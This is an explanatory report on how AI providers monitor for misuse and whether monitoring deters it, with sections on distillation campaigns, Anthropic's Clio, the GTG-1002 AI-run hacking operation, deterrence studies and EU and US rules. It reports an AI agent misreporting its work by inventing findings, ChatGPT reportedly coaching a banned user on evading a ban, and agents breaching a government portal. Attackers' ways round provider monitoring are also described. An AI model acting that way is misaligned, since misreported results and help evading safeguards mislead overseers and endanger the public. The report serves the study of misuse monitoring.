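A single message rarely reveals intent. A student, a company's security team and a thief might all use the same words to ask how a well-known break-in worked. Their other activity usually distinguishes them. The thief may then ask about a particular company's network, or return with data that could only have come from inside it.

Counting flags per account also removes many chance errors. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, 18% of harmless users who have 200 conversations will get at least one false flag. Only about 0.1% will get three or more, and about 2 in a million will get five or more. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, someone who makes ten of them will almost certainly get at least five flags.

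That calculation again assumes that errors are independent, and for some people they are not. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of a toxicologist's conversations, 200 conversations will produce about ten false flags, and the toxicologist will look as suspicious as the offender. More data of the same kind makes this worse, so somebody has to read the conversations or find out who the user is.

The person using an account may also not be its owner. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes criminals who stole a company's keys to an AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Banning the account would have cut off the victim as well as the thieves. A sudden change in how a customer uses a service is therefore worth investigating, even if the customer has a good record.

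### Mass querying to copy a model

It is easiest to see why providers should look across accounts when someone targets the AI system itself. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies do this legitimately to make small versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. The copy may lack the original's protections against misuse.

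Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would be normal for a busy programmer. The messages also looked ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as thousands of honest users might. The company became suspicious because hundreds of accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times.

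Anthropic says it found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers rarely switch at the same time like that, so the release unintentionally created a pattern that could help distinguish the campaign's traffic from theirs.

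The attributions rest on technical data that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on computer chips, a policy it already supported. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that OpenAI told a US House committee about similar conduct by DeepSeek employees. Wildeford adds in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that Google published evidence of copying campaigns at about the same time. Google's threat researchers described one that used more than 100,000 prompts. Three companies reporting the same thing is better evidence than one, though all three compete with the companies they accuse.

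OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' private written reasoning. The earliest activity dated from the first week of July. The operators did not break into any database or reach other users' stored conversations, so a monitor that watched only for intrusions would not have detected the campaign.

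OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes defenses that combine training, checks on single requests, and investigations of whole campaigns. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, attacks meant to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These figures come from OpenAI's own automated attacks and measure how well the model resists extraction, so they are weak evidence of how many campaigns the company detects.

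### Summaries of use without reading conversations

To look for misuse that its classifiers had not learned to find, Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024. Clio works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic and what the user wanted done.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
3. A language model writes a title and a short description of each group, under instructions to leave out names and other private details.
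4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Clio drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst can then learn, without reading any individual's messages, that many people are asking for a certain kind of text. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

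Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The network as a whole broke the company's rules, although no single conversation did. Clio also revealed mistakes in the existing classifiers, which had missed some harmful translation requests and had flagged job seekers working on their own résumés. The classifiers had also flagged some players of the fantasy game *Dungeons & Dragons* for violence because they were discussing combat.

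The method is weak against a careful individual because the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides anyone whose misuse resembles nobody else's. The privacy protection depends partly on who views the data, since authorized safety staff can trace some groups back to accounts. They needed that link to remove the spammers.

### The GTG-1002 case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation behind it. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and informed the authorities. On 13 November it published a report that attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

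According to Anthropic, the group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

Many of the individual requests looked like routine security work, but the accounts sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human operator works. Anthropic did not say exactly which signal first alerted it, but the signal came after the group had already broken into some of its targets. The investigation succeeded, but it only partly prevented the attacks.

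Security researchers criticized the report soon after it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organizations check whether the same attackers have broken into their systems. He also pointed out that the group's techniques were standard and that existing defenses can detect them. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, doubted that attackers could get so much more useful work out of these models than everyone else does. Others noted that Anthropic had published no evidence for blaming China, and that a company selling AI benefits from reports that its model is powerful.

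Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which at first said that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. The error was large, and it affected the number that best showed the attack was automated.

The criticism weakens some claims more than others. Anthropic had the records of what its model did, so it was in a good position to know that the operation took place. Outsiders have much less reason to accept the attribution to a government or the 80% to 90% figure, which depends on how one counts the work. The report also says that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. A company inventing a story to advertise its model would probably have left that out.

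### Threat reports in 2026

Outsiders can check somewhat more in later reports. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One concerns a group that used Claude in operations against Ukrainian and other European governments, diplomats and drone manufacturers, with more than 20 organizations among its targets. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group, and publishes indicators of compromise. It also notes that in July Microsoft had described the same technique for stealing data through hotel internet services. The GTG-1002 report lacked outside evidence of this kind.

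According to the same report, the method of running attacks described in November 2025 has since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. In one case, criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for theft and extortion, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that waits days for a pattern to build up will be too late to stop an attack this fast, although it may still prevent the next one.

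OpenAI's reports mostly cover propaganda and fraud. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes bans on two clusters of accounts, probably from China. One cluster produced comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam network in the Cambodian city of Poipet and blocked new registrations.

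OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October, covers a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. The Russians ran a fake research institute in Latin America whose local employees apparently believed it was real. The Iranian campaign used invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI's account doesn't show when the company first noticed the Iranian campaign.

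The Russian operators also used ChatGPT to write their internal reports, which gave investigators an unusually direct view of their plans. But the reports were unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* explains that the operators asked the model to find events they could claim credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could not confirm everything the reports claimed. Investigators who read a user's conversations can't assume that what the user wrote is true, because users sometimes lie to their employers as well as to chatbots.

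Each provider also has only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers use AI together with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different parts of an operation. Each part may look harmless to the company whose service is used for it. Providers share technical indicators to reduce this problem, but Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring.

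### The number that providers miss

Threat reports describe the cases that providers caught. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Even a complete list of bans would be a biased sample of misuse. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware. The share may be this high because most attackers do this, or because requests for malware are easier to recognize than requests such as translating a fraudulent email.

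A rise in bans is ambiguous. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for copying its models, and that this activity increased sharply over the summer of 2026. More people may have tried to copy the models, or OpenAI may have got better at finding them.

The random audits that work for chest X-rays are of little use for detecting misuse because it is too rare. If 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one or more of them.

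A provider can estimate how many offenders it misses by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose its classifiers find 80 harmful accounts and outside tips lead to 50, of which the classifiers had already found 40. The classifiers found 80% of the accounts in the tips, which suggests that there are about 100 harmful accounts in all. The provider knows of 90, so it has missed about 10. But outsiders tend to notice the most conspicuous offenders, whom classifiers are probably also more likely to flag, so the number missed is probably higher, perhaps much higher.

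Providers can also test their detection by having staff pose as attackers. This shows how many of the imitated attacks the system catches, but the test covers only attacks the staff think to try.

### Deciding what to do about a user

How strong a provider's evidence must be depends on the action it plans to take. A wrong refusal wastes a few minutes of an honest user's time, so an automatic system can refuse on fairly weak evidence. A provider can also ask for proof of identity or limit an account to less risky features. After the copying campaigns, Anthropic strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups. A wrong ban can make someone lose their work, which is a good reason to have a person review each ban before it takes effect.

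Referring a user to the police requires the strongest evidence. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and that the company may inform the police if the team sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

A Canadian case shows how hard that rule is to apply. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the police but concluded there was no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

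The classifier and the reviewers had both identified the right person, so better detection would not have helped. A lower threshold for referring people to the police might have helped, but it would apply to everyone. In the example at the start of this section, the two checks leave 100 false flags a day. Referring all of them would send the police more than 36,000 reports a year about harmless conversations.

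### Privacy and wrongly flagged users

In this kind of monitoring, a company examines everybody's conversations to find a very small number of offenders. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, often believing that nobody else will read what they write. If they know that a stranger might read it, some will stop asking questions they need answered.

Looking for patterns over time also requires keeping records. Anthropic's policy in 2025 allowed it to keep conversations flagged for breaking its rules for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Stored conversations can serve purposes unrelated to safety. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* was suing it over copyright. The order remained in force until September.

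Google's results suggest that people who work in computer security would get far more than their share of false flags, and the same is probably true of toxicologists, crime writers and people who study extremism. They may have little chance to object. If a reviewer reads a user's conversation and dismisses the flag, the user will usually never know. Banned users can often appeal, but it is hard to contest a ban without knowing exactly what triggered it, and providers are reluctant to explain because the explanation would help real offenders.

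Providers can partly address the privacy concerns that monitoring raises. A probe that scores an exchange without storing it reveals no more to a human than a spam filter does, and in the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the probe cleared about 94.5% of traffic without a second check. Methods like Clio let staff study patterns of use while reading less of users' conversations. Providers can also delete unflagged conversations quickly, restrict and log access to the rest, and require human review before a ban. People whose work regularly triggers false alarms can get more freedom by proving who they are, but doing so means giving up some privacy.

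These replies are strongest for automatic refusals and weakest for long storage and referral to the police. An automatic refusal needs no lasting record and does limited damage when it is wrong. But a case like GTG-1002 or the copying campaigns would be very hard to reconstruct without records of what many accounts did over weeks. To catch such operations, a provider has to keep some data about innocent people. It can defend this better if it publishes how many accounts it flags, how many users appeal and how often it was wrong.

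## Does monitoring deter bad actors?

Monitoring probably deters some casual misuse, but it is much less effective against people who have a lot to gain and little to lose. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether people misuse a chatbot less when they know they are being monitored. The most relevant studies are of computer intruders, customers of illegal online services, and people who search for illegal images.

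### Stopping an act and deterring it

A provider that refuses to write a fraudulent email blocks that email, but it deters only people who decide not to ask in the first place. They might decide this because they expect a refusal, which is deterrence by denial, or because they expect a ban or police involvement, which is deterrence by punishment.

People are deterred by monitoring only if they believe they may be watched. A hidden monitor can therefore stop an act but cannot deter anyone, and a warning on the screen may deter people at least until they find out that nobody is watching.

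Deterrence is also hard to measure, because a deterred person leaves nothing in the provider's logs. If harmful requests fall by half after a wave of bans, the provider can't tell from the logs whether the offenders gave up, moved to another provider, or learned to write requests that the classifier misses.

### Weighing the penalty against the gain

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as a choice in which people weigh what they might gain against what they might lose. In its simplest form, his condition is that a threat deters an act when

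p × f > g

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, f is the penalty and g is the gain. This version assumes that offenders keep the gain even if someone catches them, and that they care only about the average result.

Suppose a scammer makes $200 a day by using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails. The provider catches the scammer every evening and bans the account, but a new account costs only $5 in time and phone numbers. The expected penalty is $5 a day, far below the $200 gain. Better detection would not deter the scammer, because the chance of being caught is already 100%.

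Suppose the scammer also faces prosecution and would consider a conviction as bad as losing $50,000. A conviction requires the provider to notice the fraud, somebody to connect the account to a real person, and a prosecutor to win the case.

| Situation | Provider notices | Somebody identifies the scammer | Prosecutor wins | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitoring | 50% | 10% | 5% | $125 |
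| Perfect monitoring | 100% | 10% | 5% | $250 |
| Perfect monitoring, scammer well hidden | 100% | 1% | 5% | $25 |

The expected penalty exceeds $200 only when monitoring is perfect and the scammer is poorly hidden. Monitoring deters through punishment only if the other steps needed to punish someone also succeed. Those steps mostly fail for hackers who work for a government, like the group behind the GTG-1002 operation, because their own country is unlikely to prosecute them.

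Denial instead reduces the gain from misuse. If the provider's safeguards block 98% of the scammer's attempts, a day's work brings in $4 on average, so even the $5 cost of a new account makes the scam unprofitable. A ban that deters nobody by itself can therefore become useful when refusals are reliable.

### Certainty against severity

Under Becker's condition, the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty are interchangeable. A 50% chance of losing $1,000 should deter as well as a 1% chance of losing $50,000, since both cost $500 on average. If that were true, the cheapest policy would be to catch few people and punish them harshly.

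The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment" in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), its summary of an essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. Even a draconian sentence does little to deter people who think they will probably get away with a crime. In a companion review, *Deterrence* (2013), Nagin reports that studies of changes in police presence consistently find that it deters crime, while making long prison sentences longer has a modest effect at most.

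This suggests that an AI provider would deter more misuse by responding quickly to most of it, even with small penalties, than by punishing a few users severely. But the penalty has to matter at least a little to the user, and the scammer in the example doesn't care about losing the account, even though the loss is certain. The findings about police presence also may not fully apply to AI monitoring. An officer on a street corner makes a crime harder to commit as well as riskier, so part of the effect may come from the added difficulty.

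### Warnings to computer intruders

The experiments closest to AI-assisted hacking used decoy computers that researchers had built for intruders to attack. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set some of these computers to display a warning after someone broke in and others to display none. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

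The warning made intruders' visits significantly shorter, but it did not make them leave immediately or come back less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, where people keep offending but limit how much they do or how long they spend on it.

The effect on repeat visits was weaker on computers with a fast internet connection. That fits Becker's condition, because an intruder can do more with such a machine and so loses more by leaving it.

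A shorter visit is only a partial success, because an intruder who leaves early may have done less damage or may have worked faster. When an AI agent does the breaking in, it may ignore a warning without telling the person behind it, so the person who could go to prison never sees it. An AI provider, however, can show its warning to the person giving the instructions before any break-in happens.

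### Police action against sellers of attacks

Illegal websites called booters charge $10 to $20 a month to flood targets with internet traffic until they go offline. Customers with few technical skills can rent an ability they lack, which makes this market a fairly good comparison for AI misuse.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks per week over five years, using decoy machines that attackers had unknowingly drawn into their attacks. The researchers estimated the normal number of attacks for each week, allowing for the season, and looked for drops after police action. They also checked the results against the running totals that booters display on their websites.

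| Action | Change in attacks |
|---|---|
| Widely reported court cases | No consistent effect |
| Closing a single booter | A significant but short drop |
| Closing the booter section of HackForums, a large hacking forum, in October 2016 | Lower for 13 weeks |
| Seizing 15 web addresses and arresting three operators in December 2018 | A third lower for at least 10 weeks |

Disrupting what many offenders depended on worked better than making an example of a few, which did little even when newspapers covered it. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency also bought Google adverts warning young people who searched for booters that booter attacks are illegal. In slides for a talk about the study, Collier and colleagues list advertising among the measures that worked.

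There was no control group, so other events may explain part of the drops. The HackForums closure came seven weeks after the arrest of two men accused of running a large booter, and one week after an attack that cut off Twitter and Netflix for many users. Any of these three events might have frightened people.

Some of the trade also moved elsewhere. A replacement forum opened a few months after the closure and gained almost 800 members and more than 7,000 posts before it shut in April 2018.

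The slides describe it as unusual for police action to work in a market like this one. Booters need people to maintain their servers, and that work is tedious and earns little respect. Help Net Security's *Targeted online messaging dissuading young gamers from getting involved in cybercrime* quotes Thomas as saying, "Even people running booter services think booting is lame." People who use AI for espionage or large frauds are probably more committed. The best AI parallel may be the people who resell stolen or fraudulent accounts, since many offenders can depend on one supplier.

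### Warnings about illegal images

The only randomized trials cited here that measured whether people went ahead with an act come from research on child sexual abuse material. Prichard and his colleagues in Australia built a fitness website for young men and placed on it a fake advert for "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for illegal images. Of the visitors who clicked on the advert, 73% of those who saw no warning tried to enter the advertised site, compared with 50% of those who first saw a message about police monitoring or criminal law.

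Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues then repeated the trial in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), using an advert that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The website randomly assigned the 528 people who clicked on the advert to three groups. One group went straight to the fake site's front page. The other two first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, one as plain text and the other with a cartoon of a man being arrested.

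| Group | Clicked on the advert | Reached the front page | Tried to enter | Share who tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 | 60% |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 | 43% |
| Text and cartoon | 249 | 117 | 94 | 38% |

The difference between the two warnings was small enough to be due to chance, so the picture of an arrest may have added nothing.

The warnings seem to have mainly deterred people who were not very determined. Of those who clicked past a warning and reached the front page, 79% tried to enter, compared with 64% of those who had seen no warning. If warnings in a chatbot work the same way, the users who remain will be fewer but more determined, so the danger may fall by less than the number of users does.

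The trial also can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the interruption. Everybody who saw a warning had to click past an extra page, and no group saw a page with a neutral message. Some people may have left because the extra click gave them time to reconsider, or because it was annoying.

A much larger study in 2025 did include a neutral message. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, worked with Ahmia, a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Ahmia blocks searches for abuse material and shows a page with a link to an anonymous self-help program. Over 140 days, 3.1 million of 19.6 million searches triggered this page. For the second half of that period, the researchers replaced the old page with nine messages, one neutral and eight about the law, the harm to children, self-control or distress.

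The share of warnings that led to a click for help rose from 8.7% to 15.7%. Part of the rise came from a simpler page layout, since even the neutral message led to a click 12.2% of the time on the days when Ahmia chose messages at random. But the share of searches for banned terms did not fall detectably. The odds fell by an estimated 8%, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a 25% fall to a 13% rise. The messages about arrest did no better than the neutral one at reducing these searches.

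Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that a threat to trace someone is less believable on a network designed to prevent tracing, which is probably the most useful result for AI. A provider can make this threat believable to a user whose name and bank card it knows, but it means little to an anonymous user. However, the study only compared new warnings with an old one. The people searching had also already passed up more open websites, and earlier blocking and warnings may have driven away those who were easiest to deter.

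Results from the open web look better but are harder to interpret. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied 4.4 million warnings on the British version of Pornhub and found that searches for abuse material declined over the study period. They had no figures from before the warnings began, and they could not tell whether people had stopped searching or moved to another website.

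Interviews with people arrested or convicted for such offenses are less encouraging. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants said they had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one carried on. This is weak evidence against warnings, because anyone a warning had stopped would not have been in the sample.

### A ban without a referral

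The best-documented AI case is the Tumbler Ridge shooting of 10 February 2026, described in the previous section. OpenAI had banned the attacker eight months earlier without telling the police. Canadian police say the 18-year-old attacker wounded about 25 people, besides the eight who died, and then killed herself (Seal, 2026, *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack*). Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Seal adds that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated the case and some had urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

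OpenAI said it avoided referring people to police too readily because of privacy concerns and the distress an unannounced visit can cause, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

The ban did not stop the user from opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. ChatGPT may even have helped her. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says an investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones* found that the chatbot had given her tips on avoiding another ban. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist behind the investigation was still trying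 to get answers from OpenAI in late September.

OpenAI said in the letter that mental health and behavioral experts now help review difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a threat serious. It said it would have referred this account to the police under the new rules. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying this out.

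Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police. On 30 October, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown, so we can't tell how many referrals concerned real plans. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking.

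More referrals may well save lives, but probably not through deterrence. Someone who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear prosecution. In such a case, a referral helps if the police or a doctor reaches the person in time to stop the act. Referrals could even make the next person more careful about what they type, leaving the provider with nothing to refer.

### Making a penalty stick

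A ban is a weak deterrent when the user can cheaply open a new account. According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies it accused of copying its models used about 24,000 accounts, so losing any one of them hardly mattered.

Identity checks make a ban more expensive. If the scammer in the earlier example had to buy a stolen identity for $300 to open each new account, a ban that was certain to happen would cost more than the $200 the scammer earned in a day. Checks also make it easier to connect an account to a person, which is the weakest step in the table when the offender is well hidden. A provider can also restrict its most dangerous features to people it has vetted. Identity checks fail when an offender uses somebody else's account, as the criminals did when they used a company's stolen key for about three weeks.

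Britain's age checks for pornography sites give some idea of how people respond. In *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults’ Psychosexual Responses*, some participants said they watched less because the checks were too much effort, while others used a VPN to appear to be in another country. These accounts come from a few young adults describing a legal activity, so they show the range of reactions but not how common each one is.

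Lawsuits against users are a stronger threat, at least in theory. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to get around the safeguards on its AI services. It later named four members, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. An American judgment threatens the defendant in Britain more than the one in Iran. The booter study also gives little reason to expect a few publicized cases to deter others. Suing to take away a group's website or tools may help more, because it makes the offense harder for everyone who relied on them.

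### Moving to another model

A user deterred by one company's monitoring may switch to another company's model, since several companies sell capable ones. How well monitoring deters misuse overall therefore depends on the least careful provider whose model is good enough for the job.

Monitoring is harder with open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The developer then has no conversations to read and no account to ban. Users can also retrain the model to stop it from refusing requests, and the developer can't recall it. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people rent them from hosting companies, which could do some monitoring.

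How much this undermines monitoring depends on the task. Suppose our scammer could make $180 a day with a free open-weight model instead of $200 with the best closed one. Driving the scammer off the closed model would prevent only a tenth of the harm. This is probably the case for fraudulent emails, because even a mediocre model writes fluent ones.

Monitoring can delay misuse that only the newest closed models make possible. If those models can find a certain kind of security flaw and open-weight models catch up eight months later, good monitoring gives software companies eight months to find and fix such flaws first. Campaigns to copy closed models shorten that time, which is one reason for providers to look for them. The average gap on general tests is only a rough guide to the delay, because an open-weight model can be far behind overall and still be good enough for a particular crime.

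Displacement weakens the case for monitoring but doesn't defeat it. Switching to another tool takes effort, and some people don't bother. When the police closed several booters in December 2018, attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks, even though plenty of other booters were still available. People who do switch may get a worse tool or take longer, and a delay can give a victim time to repair a system or an angry person time to calm down. This argument is much weaker for a patient and well-funded group.

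### Deterring honest users

Visible monitoring also discourages people who mean no harm, and they may be easier to deter than criminals. In Becker's terms, they often gain little from an answer, so even a small chance that a stranger will read their question can outweigh the benefit.

Harmless users far outnumber those who intend harm. Suppose 100 of a service's million users intend harm, and a prominent warning deters 30 of them but also drives away 1% of everyone else. The service then loses about 10,000 harmless users, more than 300 for each person deterred from harm. That may be justified to prevent attacks with biological weapons, but hardly to prevent spam.

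A provider can limit this drawback by warning only people whose requests look dangerous, as Ahmia does. But Ahmia's list of 1,281 banned terms includes "porn", on the grounds that broad sexual searches there are strongly associated with abuse material, so someone looking for legal pornography gets a page about child abuse. Most people who ask a general chatbot about poisons or explosives have an ordinary reason, so a similar list there would mostly warn people who meant no harm.

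## Who is required to monitor, and is it done?

As of December 2026, few organizations have a binding duty to measure how well an AI system works after release. The European Union has written the broadest duty of this kind but has postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest. Most rules already in force only require a company to report serious harm once it knows about it. Many hospitals say they monitor their models anyway, though it is unclear how carefully.

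### Europe's postponed duties

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education or border control, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must monitor it as the provider's instructions describe and tell the provider about problems.

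Article 72 sets no measure, threshold or frequency for monitoring. The European Commission originally had until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The online commentary *Article 72* explains that under the amended law the Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the first providers have to comply.

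Article 73 covers serious incidents. The provider must report them to the authorities of the country where they happened, and the time limit depends on the harm. These are the limits in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
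| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. If a deployer discovers the incident and the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer must make the report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Providers that neglect their duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

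A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. This is sensible, since OpenAI spent a month checking facts before it warned Australia that its agents had breached the Medicare portal. But the time limits don't prevent late discovery, because they start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident. A provider that never looks at its system's results may never have anything to report, so Article 73 works only if providers do the monitoring that Article 72 requires.

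For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers report deaths and injuries under the EU's medical device law, which already applies and has similar time limits.

Neither article binds anyone in practice yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. This exemption is poorly suited to the problem, because an unchanged model can become dangerous when its surroundings change.

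Since 2 August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have had to evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission (2025) does not cover these reports. A voluntary code of practice sets time limits for them, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model. The AI Office has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

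### Rules in the United States

Afdideh and colleagues count more than 1,500 AI medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by June 2026. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either, or within five working days if it must act quickly to prevent serious harm to the public. A hospital that learns of a death linked to a device must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. The FDA can send warning letters to companies that break these rules, and can ask a court to seize their products or stop sales.

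A manufacturer usually needs new FDA clearance before it makes a significant change to a device. It can avoid this if the agency approves a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the intended changes and the tests that each new version must pass. The FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may be selling the device illegally.

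Afdideh and colleagues built software that could carry out such a plan. In their test, a sepsis model initially caught 72.3% of cases, which the researchers used as a fixed baseline. After retraining on data contaminated with records from another hospital, a new version caught 70.2%. That was above the 66% minimum but more than 1.5 points below the baseline, so the software referred the new version for clinical review. Without a fixed baseline, a model could lose a little accuracy with each update and still pass every time. The researchers chose these thresholds only as illustrations, and the FDA has not set general ones.

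The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a particular device after sale, but it does not generally require manufacturers to measure an AI device's accuracy in use. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure this, and said it was not announcing new expectations.

US federal agencies have a more direct duty to monitor AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to begin testing these systems before use and monitoring them afterwards for poor performance and harm. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver and reports it to the budget office. The memo largely lets each agency choose its measures and thresholds.

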